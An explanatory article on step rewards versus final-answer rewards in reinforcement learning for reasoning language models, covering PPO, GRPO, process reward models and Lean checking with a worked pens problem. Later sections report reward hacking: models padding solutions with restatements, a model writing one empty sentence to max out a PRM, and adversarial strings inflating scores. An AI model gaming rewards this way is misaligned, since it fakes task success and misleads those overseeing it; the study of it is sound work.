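# Step Rewards and Final-Answer Rewards in Training Language Models to Reason

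## How rewards train a model that reasons in steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, giving it a number called a reward, and changing it so that actions with high rewards become more likely. AI developers use it to make large language models better at mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps to solve. The model writes a solution, a scorer grades it, and the training algorithm uses the grade to adjust the model. Developers have to decide what to reward. A *final-answer reward* (also called an outcome reward) depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A *step reward* (or process reward) is a reward, positive or negative, for an intermediate step of the solution. Many designs use both. The choice affects how fast the model improves, whether its solutions are sound, how long they get, and whether it learns to get rewards without solving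 the problem.

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it takes the problem and everything written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this in the field's standard terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, the rule that turns states into probabilities for actions, is the model itself. Each action leads to exactly one next state, which is the old text with the new token added. One complete solution sampled during training is a *rollout*.

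A *step* is a unit larger than a token, such as a line or a sentence, that a scorer can grade separately. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line of a solution as one action. This is consistent with treating each token as an action, because the probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

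Pan and colleagues assign a reward to every token, nearly all of them zero. With a final-answer reward, only the last token of the solution has a nonzero reward. With step rewards, the last token of each step gets the reward for that step.

### Four solutions to one problem

One small problem will serve as the example throughout. Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and 5 of the pens are broken. How many pens are good? The answer is 31. Suppose the model samples four rollouts.

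| Solution | Steps | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3×12=36; 36−5=31 | 31, right |
| B | 3×12=36; 36−5=32 | 32, wrong |
| C | 3×12=34; 34−3=31 | 31, right |
| D | the two steps of A, plus three restatements of the question | 31, right |

A is sound. B is correct until a mistake at the end. C has the wrong product and then subtracts the wrong number of pens, but the two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct. D contains the same mathematics as A with more text.

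### From a reward to an update

The *return* from a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the solution. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected return, which is the average total reward over all the solutions the model might write. There are too many possible solutions to compute this average exactly, but a trainer can estimate from samples which way to move the parameters.

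The trick is a piece of calculus. A rollout with probability *p* and return *R* contributes *p* × *R* to the average, and the slope of *p* equals *p* times the slope of log *p*. Sampled rollouts already turn up in proportion to *p*. So it is enough to take the slope of each sampled rollout's log-probability and weight it by what the rollout earned. This is the *policy gradient*. Written token by token, one rollout contributes

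Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(token t | text before it)

where π is the model's probability, ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters, and Aₜ is the weight on token t. A positive weight makes that token more likely in that context and a negative weight makes it less likely. The size of the weight sets how hard the push is.

The simplest weight for token t is the return from that token onward. Earlier rewards are left out because the token cannot affect them. This weight works, but it makes the updates noisy. If solutions A, C and D receive a reward of 1 and B receives 0, the update directly raises the probabilities of A, C and D, while B becomes less likely only because the others become more likely. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward the model would have received anyway. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so giving them all the same weight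 has no effect on average. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen token therefore leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and a good one removes much of the noise.

The result of the subtraction is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a step or solution did than expected. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the standard definition, which is the expected reward after taking the action minus the expected reward before it. If a model gets the pen problem right three times in four, the baseline is 0.75, so a right answer has an advantage of +0.25 and a wrong one has −0.75. A rare failure on an easy problem therefore counts more than a routine success, while on a hard problem a rare success counts more than a routine failure.

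### How PPO and GRPO estimate the advantage

Two algorithms are common in this field, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets it from a value model, a second network trained alongside the model to predict the remaining return from a partial solution. PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction from its value when the model generated the rollout, moving it further doesn't increase the objective.

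PPO turns predictions into advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation. Its setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value model's running predictions. Suppose each line of Solution B is one action, and the value model puts the chance of success at 0.75 before the first line and 0.9 after it. With λ at 0, the first line's advantage is 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15 and the second's is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so only the line with the slip is penalized. With λ at 1, each line's advantage is the actual return, 0, minus the prediction made just before it. That gives −0.75 for the first line and −0.9 for the second, so the correct first line is penalized too. A low λ assigns credit more precisely, but only if the predictions are accurate.

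The value model's running predictions are hard to get right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives two reasons. The value model often has only the final reward to learn from. And in long solutions, the model being trained tends to revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so the early text is a poor guide to the outcome. The paper also compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition math problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting of λ = 0.95, but came close when λ was tuned to 1.0. This is one modest model on one task, but the result fits the explanation, since PPO did best when it relied least on the running predictions.

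The rival is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO does without the value model, which in PPO is usually about as large as the model in training and costs memory and computation to match. Instead it samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and lets the group supply the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

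Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16. This operation is called *group normalisation*, and a separate section covers the consequences of the division. Because of the subtraction, if every rollout in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with a correctness-only reward, filters out such groups.

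Developers who train language models with PPO usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and GRPO included one from the outset. This *KL penalty* is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference. With PPO, developers subtract from each token's reward a penalty proportional to the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the token and the reference's. GRPO instead puts the penalty into the training objective as a separate term. The purpose stated in *DeepSeekMath* is to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, which occurs when the trained model drifts towards text that the reward model overrates.

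*DeepSeek-R1* argues that PPO's way of applying the penalty may limit the length of the reasoning, because it in effect adds a small reward or deduction at every token, and these add up over the solution. DeepSeek's own run used GRPO with a very light penalty (a coefficient of 0.001, against 0.04 in the earlier work) and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 updates. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* later dropped the penalty entirely to encourage exploration, following a GRPO variant named DAPO. The penalty is less necessary when a rule checks the answer, because there is no learned scorer to fool.

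### One reward, the same credit everywhere

With a final-answer reward, GRPO turns each rollout's single reward into one advantage and gives that advantage to every token in the rollout. In the pens example, the rewards of A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Every line of A, C and D therefore gets an advantage of +0.58, and every line of B gets −1.73.

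So B's correct first line gets the same penalty as its wrong last line, and both of C's wrong lines get a bonus. On balance, training on this group makes the right product less likely and the wrong one more likely. The step 3×12=36 occurs in A, B and D, and its three pushes sum to 0.58 + 0.58 − 1.73, or about −0.58. The step 3×12=34 occurs only in C and gets +0.58. GRPO also weights rollouts by length, which changes the sizes here but not the signs.

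Four rollouts are a small sample. Over many groups, solutions that open with 36 will end in 31 far more often than solutions that open with 34, so on average the updates to the first line will favor 36. The final-answer reward is a noisy measure of individual steps, but it does not systematically penalize good ones. Averaging does not fix the second line of C, however. Once the model has written 34, subtracting 3 gives the rewarded answer every time, so the final-answer reward will keep strengthening that line.

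Deciding how much each step contributed to the result is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as solutions get longer. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter solutions. The pen problem takes two lines, but DeepSeek's R1 model averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, and every token in a solution gets the same reward. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, a run averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails, a bad tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of good actions after it.

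### Paying for steps as well

Step rewards are the obvious remedy. Suppose a scorer checks each step of the four solutions, and the trainer adds 0.2 to a solution's reward for every step the scorer accepts, subtracts 0.2 for every step it rejects, and adds 1 for a correct final answer. Suppose also that the scorer accepts restatements of the question because they contain nothing false. It rejects C's second step because, although the arithmetic is correct, the step subtracts 3 pens instead of the 5 in the problem.

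| Solution | Step rewards | Final-answer reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, sound | +0.2, +0.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B, slips at the end | +0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, right by luck | −0.2, −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D, A with restatements | +0.2, five times | 1 | 2.0 |

The scheme can separate solutions that tied under the final-answer reward, such as A and C, which now differ by 0.8. It can also give different credit to steps within a solution. In B, the return is 0 from the first step and −0.2 from the second, so the incorrect second step gets less credit than the correct first step. *DeepSeekMath* tried a similar version of GRPO that normalises all the step scores in a group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores still to come.

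Nobody would choose this ranking, though. D ranks first because of *padding*, which means steps that earn reward without helping to solve the problem. With no limit on length, a model could raise its total indefinitely by restating the question. C also ranks above B, even though C has no sound step and B was one digit away from a sound solution. This second result is easier to defend, since C gives the right answer and a user who needs only the number would prefer it. But a model that learns from C learns something that will fail on the next problem. The rest of the text explains what causes this ranking and how it might be corrected.

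### From step supervision to DeepSeek-R1

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind first compared the two kinds of feedback in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone gave a final-answer error of 23.5%, similar to the 22.3% from imitating human-written solutions, though the two methods differed in how sound their steps were. A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger base model, the harder MATH problems and far more human labels, with 800,000 judgements of single steps across 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step, and had it choose among many sampled solutions to each problem. Its top choice was right on 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 problems, clearly better than the choices of a reward model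 trained on final answers. These two large reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment on identical data also favoured step-level feedback. However, neither study tested step rewards in a policy gradient. Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, which samples many candidates and trains the model to imitate the good ones, but doesn't train it against the rest. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

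*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, used final-answer rewards instead of step rewards. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a base model with no prior training on worked solutions. Its reward came from rules that checked whether the answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests and, with equal weight, whether the reasoning sat between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for answers or for steps, because it had found such models open to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge (automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling does not scale), and a learned scorer invites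 hacking and needs retraining. The PRM did help to rerank finished solutions, but DeepSeek judged its benefit in large-scale training too small for the extra computation. This account comes from one influential team and gives reasons but no measurements, and DeepSeek adds that its failure does not imply that the method cannot work.

### Where practice stands in 2026

Reinforcement learning for language models still relies mostly on final-answer rewards. Zhang, whose survey runs to the end of July 2026, describes this reliance as increasing and attributes the surge of work on credit assignment to it. The survey includes 69 papers since January 2024, of which 56 propose a method that directly changes how credit is assigned to the parts of a solution. Of these, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents or a mixture, and 4 concern several agents at once. These counts of published methods indicate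 what researchers are trying, but they are weak evidence of what the large laboratories run. They also don't show which method is best, and Zhang declines to rank methods across papers.

Researchers still score individual steps, but they have become warier of relying on a learned scorer alone. *VeriGate* (2026), which adds step-level supervision to GRPO and gates it with a verifier, says that PRMs improve credit assignment and speed up learning. But it calls naive reliance on them as the main reward problematic, because a model in training can exploit a scorer's systematic quirks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further, arguing that PRMs bring back, at every step, the exploitable learned judge that rule-based checking had removed from the final answer. It proposes checking steps with a program that tests each operation against its declared input and output types. This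 check needs no step labels and leaves no learned judge to exploit, but a check on types alone would accept 3×12=34, because 34 and 36 are both numbers.

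## What a reward for an intermediate step measures

In the pens example, the scorer accepted every step that contained nothing false, so it rewarded D's three restatements of the question. Another scorer might reward a step only if it helps to solve the problem, or in proportion to the chance that the final answer will be 31. A step can have one of these properties without the others.

A step is *logically correct* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whatever happens later. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains its scorer on this definition. Some cases are borderline. After the mistake 3×12=34, the step 34−5=29 follows from the text before it but is false about the boxes. True statements without a justification are also unclear cases. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a scorer for proofs in ordinary language, counts the first unjustified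 step as an error. ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions with human-marked errors, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its scorer's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

The *chance of success*, V(s), is the probability that a particular model reaches the correct answer when it continues from the partial solution s. It is a property of the whole partial solution, and it also depends on which model continues. A strong model will correct an error such as 3×12=34 more often than a weak one, so the same partial solution containing that error has a higher V with the strong model.

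*Usefulness* is the step's own contribution. It can be defined exactly as the change in the chance of success, V(after the step) − V(before the step). A later section covers rewards for this change. Human labellers judge usefulness more loosely, by whether the step makes progress.

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort PRMs by whether their labels stand for correctness or for the chance of success. They point out that a correct step doesn't always have a higher chance of leading to the right answer than an incorrect one. In Solution C, for example, the incorrect step 34−3=31 makes the right answer certain.

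Some steps are hard to score because these properties disagree about them.

| Hard case | Example in the pens problem |
| --- | --- |
| True but useless step | After 3×12=36: "36 is an even number." |
| Error later corrected | "3×12=34. No, 3×12=36." |
| Correct step on a path that cannot succeed | "Count the good pens box by box. Box 1 holds 12 pens." |
| Restatement of the question | After 3×12=36: "There are 3 boxes of 12 pens." |

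The box-by-box plan cannot succeed because the problem doesn't specify which boxes contain the broken pens. A model could drop the plan, but suppose it doesn't.

### Human labels

In PRM800K, a collection of human labels that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, labellers marked a step *neutral* if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and *positive* if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked all other steps *negative*. The labels therefore measure usefulness as well as correctness. The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution; seeing one might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

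Under these rules, both the restatement and the remark about even numbers are neutral. The trainer must still decide how much to reward a neutral step. When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to rank finished solutions, the best method counted neutral steps as positive. That is harmless for ranking, but in training it would reward useless steps.

The first phase of labelling produced something similar by accident. Labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences" of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. For the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and had labellers stop at the first negative step. If a solution makes an error and later corrects it, the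 error therefore gets a negative label and the correction gets no label.

The box-by-box step would probably be labelled neutral, since the instructions put poor but technically valid suggestions in that class. A labeller who missed the dead end might mark it positive. Another convention treats the step as an error. *AutoPRM* (2024), following Uesato and colleagues, counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if nobody can reach the correct solution without revising it. It then labels all later steps incorrect, including any that correct the error.

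### Sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an estimate of the chance of success. They had a language model, the *completer*, finish the solution N times from the step in question, and checked the answers. They turned the results into a label in two ways:

- any succeeds: the label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise
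- fraction that succeed: the label is the number of correct continuations divided by N

Suppose a completer writes 8 continuations from each of these points in the pens problem.

| Partial solution | Correct out of 8 | Any succeeds | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3×12=36 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3×12=36, then a restatement | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3×12=34 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3×12=34; 34−3=31 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
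| The box-by-box plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The restatement gets a high score because it follows a good step. C's wrong second line gets the highest fraction. The "any succeeds" rule also gives the wrong product the same label as the right one, because two continuations corrected the error or cancelled it out.

More continuations make the fraction more accurate. If the true chance V is 0.25, the fraction's standard error is about 0.15 with 8 continuations and half that with 32. But more continuations also make the "any succeeds" rule more lenient. The rule accepts a step with probability 1 − (1 − V)^N, which for the same V is 68% with 4 continuations, 90% with 8 and 99% with 16. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the "any succeeds" labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less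 accurate at larger N, while the fractions kept getting closer to the human labels. They still used the "any succeeds" rule with N = 8 for their main training set, because it was easier to train on. Scorers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

They then used the resulting PRM as a reward in PPO, given at the end of each step. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a reward model trained on final answers reached 81.8% and 31.3%. This is evidence that step rewards can help, but both rewards came from learned models, so the results do not show how step rewards compare with a rule that checks the final answer exactly, as in DeepSeek-R1.

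Developers still use continuations. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses them to train a model that writes software tests. It compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it, so a step no longer gets a positive label just because the steps before it were good. If the earlier rate was zero, or the step is the first, a positive label requires a success rate of at least 0.5. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, or about 10%.

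### Model judges

A developer can also have a capable language model grade each step using a written rubric. The score then measures whatever the rubric defines, to the extent that the model can apply it. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) gives the top grade to steps that are correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and sensible in direction. A step that corrects an earlier mistake can also get this grade, as can a step that goes in the wrong direction if the approach is logical. Correct steps that add little, such as restatements, get the middle grade. Steps that take extensive effort to verify get the lowest grade, so a model that followed the rubric would penalize a correct step that is hard to verify.

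Judges are much less reliable about usefulness than about answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to look up information before answering. The researchers checked 50 runs by hand and agreed with their judge on 84% of the step labels. Agreement between the judge and a frontier model, measured by κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether the step added new useful information. A judge needs to make this distinction to tell useful reasoning from padding. The 0.12 is a rough figure, because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the comparison.

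### Scores from final-answer labels alone

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets step rewards without labelling any steps. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The trainer starts with a reference language model and trains a second model, the implicit PRM, alongside it. The reward for token t is

rₜ = β · log [ π_φ(token t | text before it) / π_ref(token t | text before it) ]

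where π_φ is the probability that the implicit PRM gives the token, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The sum of rₜ over a whole solution is that solution's score. The trainer converts this score into a probability with the logistic function and adjusts the implicit PRM until the probability predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward for a step is the sum over the step's tokens.

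For example, with β = 1 and each line treated as a single token, if the implicit PRM gives 3×12=36 a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.8, the reward is log(0.9/0.8), or about +0.12. If they give 3×12=34 probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, that line's reward is about −1.61. The updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME applies this formula to each new batch of rollouts during training and updates the implicit PRM on their final-answer labels. Unlike a fixed PRM, the implicit PRM can therefore adapt as the model changes.

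The meaning of the individual step rewards is less clear, because the final-answer label constrains only their total. A two-step solution with rewards of +2 and −1 has the same total as one with 0 and +1, so both fit the label equally well. Different solutions often share their opening lines, which narrows the possible step rewards but doesn't determine them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes the mismatch between fitting the score to whole solutions and using it on partial ones. The sign of the reward isn't guaranteed in any of the hard cases. A restatement gets a positive reward if restatements are more common in correct solutions, and C's two wrong lines are counted as part of a successful solution.

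The scores may still be useful despite these objections. In the experiments in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, adding the step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME is limited to outcomes that are simply right or wrong. The paper's own method uses the same log-ratio for agents but trains it on pairs of runs, so that the better run gets the higher total.

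### Exact checkers

In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof. One such program is Lean, a proof assistant that verifies proofs written in its own formal language. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called *tactics*, each of which changes what remains to be proved. If a tactic fails, Lean reports where the error occurred.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into step rewards. Every tactic in a complete, valid proof gets 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.1, because the later ones depend on an invalid step. The algorithm subtracts the proportion of valid proofs in the group from each reward. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually determines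 the kind of tactic.

Kim and Yun sampled four proofs per theorem. If only one is valid, the step part of the advantage is +0.75 for each tactic in that proof. In the three failed proofs, it is −0.30 before the error and −0.35 from the error onward. If all four fail, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but here the step part is −0.05 or −0.1, so they still affect the model.

They trained STP-Lean, a theorem-proving model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. They tested it on MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). Each score is the percentage of theorems for which at least one of 64 sampled proofs was valid.

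| Training reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Whole proof and tactics | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Whole proof and tactics, with equal penalties (−0.1) | 58.7 | 18.1 |

The combination gained 1.3 points over the whole-proof reward on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. With 32 samples per theorem, it gained 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. With a second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and 64 samples, the gains were 0.4 and 0.9 points. These gains are modest, given standard deviations of up to 1 point. Tactic rewards alone did worse than the combination in most of the tests.

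The run with equal penalties gives every tactic in a failed proof the same reward, so the reward carries no information about where the error is. The run still kept 0.8 points of the 1.3-point gain on MiniF2F, although it did worse on ProofNet. Much of the MiniF2F gain may therefore come from putting extra weight on the token that opens each tactic, and less from locating errors.

Lean checks steps exactly, but only for correctness. In one failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the trained model made nine valid substitutions of particular numbers into a general equation, then called a linear arithmetic tactic on a goal it cannot handle. The training rule gives the failed call −0.1 and each pointless substitution −0.05, the same as any valid step in a failed proof. A step that only restates an assumption can receive a higher reward. In a valid proof of a 1960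 Olympiad problem, the trained model derived 0 ≤ 1 + 2x, which the theorem already assumes, and the rule gives that tactic the full reward of 1.

Most solutions are in ordinary language, and translating them into a formal language introduces new mistakes. *LeanPRM* labels each step according to whether its Lean translation passes. In one of its examples, a proof correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The step is labelled incorrect because the translation refers to the library theorem in a form that the installed version doesn't accept.

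### Which sources reward the hard cases

For the corrected error, the table gives the score of the wrong line.

| Source of the score | True but useless step | Error later corrected | Correct step, hopeless path | Restatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | Neutral | Negative | Neutral, or positive if the labeller misses the dead end | Neutral |
| Continuations (fraction) | High if the solution was on track | Partial reward, depending on how often the completer recovers | Zero | High if the solution was on track |
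| Model judge (*VersaPRM* rubric) | Middle grade | Lowest grade, but the correction can get the top one | Top grade if the approach is logical | Middle grade |
| Log-ratio (PRIME) | No fixed sign | No fixed sign | No fixed sign | No fixed sign |
| Lean (Kim and Yun) | 1 in a valid proof, −0.05 before the error in a failed one | −0.1, as for everything after it | −0.05 | 1 in a valid proof, −0.05 before the error in a failed one |

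These sources disagree most about the hopeless path. Continuations detect it because they all fail, but a rubric can give it the top grade. None of the sources reliably penalizes restatements. Some researchers therefore measure more than one property. Liu and colleagues describe two scorers, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that predict a step's correctness and its chance of success as separate outputs.

### From ranking solutions to training on scores

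Collecting human labels or sampling many continuations for every rollout takes too much labor or compute, so developers often train a process reward model (PRM) on a limited set of them and use its scores instead. The model being trained can then learn to exploit errors in those scores, which is called reward hacking.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With one PRM, Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With another, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The Qwen PRM checks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains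 no mathematics that could be wrong.

The Skywork run instead ended with elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the reward depended on style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the mean score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain doesn't show that the mathematics improved, because almost all the answers were still wrong.

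A model of this size can solve few AIME problems whatever reward it is trained with, and Tiwari and colleagues did not repeat the training with a final-answer reward. The experiment therefore shows that a PRM's score can rise almost to its maximum without any improvement in accuracy, but not how much accuracy is lost by using a PRM instead of a final-answer reward. It also does not show how well a PRM works when combined with a check of the answer.

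Testing the scorers on fixed text did not predict these failures. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78 on average, although some corrupted solutions kept high scores. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score fell by only 0.15. They also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. On solutions not used in the search, such a string raised the small Skywork PRM's mean score from 0.305 to 0.924 but slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's. The Qwen PRM did better in both tests, yet in training a single empty sentence earned its maximum score.

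This is one reason why a scorer that ranks finished solutions well can be a poor training reward. A fixed model writes the candidates for ranking, so an empty solution rarely appears among them, but during training the scorer changes what the model writes. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. On the 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing the solution with the best PRM score gave 37.3% accuracy before PPO, against 35.1% for a majority vote over the answers. After PPO, both methods improved, but the majority vote was ahead, at 42.3% against 41.1%. The researchers attributed this to the original PRM being too weak for the stronger model. On GSM8K the PRM stayed ahead by one point. Liu and colleagues report the same contrast across the literature, with PRMs often beating final-answer reward models at selecting solutions but showing a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning.

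Ranking also needs only the order of the finished solutions, while training depends on the size of the reward at every step. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each step of A and D in the pens example. If a developer ranks solutions by their lowest step score, as Wang and colleagues did, A and D tie, and either is a fine choice because both are right. If a trainer uses the same scores as rewards and adds them up, A gets a total of 1.8 and D gets 4.5.

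## What happens when step rewards are added up

Because the return is a sum, a model that earns a reward for each step can earn more by writing more steps. This is why D got a higher return than A in the pens example.

### When padding pays

Suppose a model is ready to finish and has a chance V of giving the correct answer, which earns R. Finishing now brings R × V on average. Suppose it could first write one more step, which earns *a* and lowers the chance of a correct answer by δ. That brings *a* + R × (V − δ). The extra step therefore raises the expected return whenever

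a > R × δ

Restating the question doesn't change the mathematics, so δ is about zero and any positive reward is enough to encourage it, whatever the size of R. With R = 1, A earns 1.4 and D earns 2.0. With R = 5, they earn 5.4 and 6.0, so D still leads by 0.6. A larger R discourages padding only if the padding makes the model less accurate. Suppose a restatement worth 0.2 distracts the model into a mistake one time in ten. With R = 1, the mistakes reduce the average reward by 0.1, so the restatement still raises the total. With R = 5, they reduce it by 0.5, which is more than the restatement earns.

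Even that deterrent is limited, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Padding can lose at most R × V in total, while the step rewards grow for as long as the trainer lets the model write. With R = 1, B plus eight restatements earns 1.6, more than A, despite its wrong answer. With R = 5, B needs 28 restatements to earn more than A.

Some algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Padding then shrinks the final-answer reward by delaying it, so a harmless extra step increases the expected total only if *a* > (1 − γ) × R × V. A larger R therefore discourages padding, but only slightly. With γ = 0.99 and an answer that is certain to be correct, R has to exceed 20 to cancel a step reward of 0.2. Discounting also reduces the credit that early steps get for a correct answer, and trainers of language models often set γ to 1, which removes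 discounting.

The problem predates language models and is easy to reproduce without them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every move forward, so fifty moves added up to as much as a final reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. A bonus given only once, for picking up the key, can't accumulate this way, though the researchers point out that it can still change which behavior gets the most reward.

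Padding can also earn reward when it does serious damage. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge rewards a video-editing agent for good habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. When this process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write the same critique repeatedly, and its process reward also rose while its outcome reward fell.

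Adding up scores on the criteria of a grading rubric creates a similar incentive to adding up step rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on summed rubric scores for medical advice raised coverage of relevant content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its level before training. In one answer, the referral to emergency care first appears after two thousand characters.

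### When stopping early pays

Negative step rewards create the opposite incentive. Suppose the remaining steps of a solution add *c* in penalties on average and raise the chance of a correct answer by *g*. Writing them increases the expected total reward only if R × *g* > *c*.

For example, a scorer might give 0 for an acceptable step and −0.2 for a rejected one. On a hard problem, the model might need six steps, get half of them wrong on average, and reach the right answer one time in ten. With R = 1, the expected reward is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for attempting the problem and 0 for writing nothing. Raising R helps in this case because giving up lowers accuracy, and once R exceeds 6, attempting the problem has the higher expected reward. But if the model never solves the problem, *g* is zero and writing nothing has the higher expected reward at any R.

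If a scorer gives both positive and negative rewards, the model can get the highest total reward by writing many safe steps and avoiding risky ones. In mathematics, the risky steps are usually the calculations.

### Padding in a trained language model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed what this does to a model that solves math problems. They used PPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five passes (epochs) through a set of problems. They gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer and added the scores of a PRM, with a weight of 1. The PRM had been trained under the "any succeeds" rule, with 8 sampled continuations per step. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always chooses its most probable next token.

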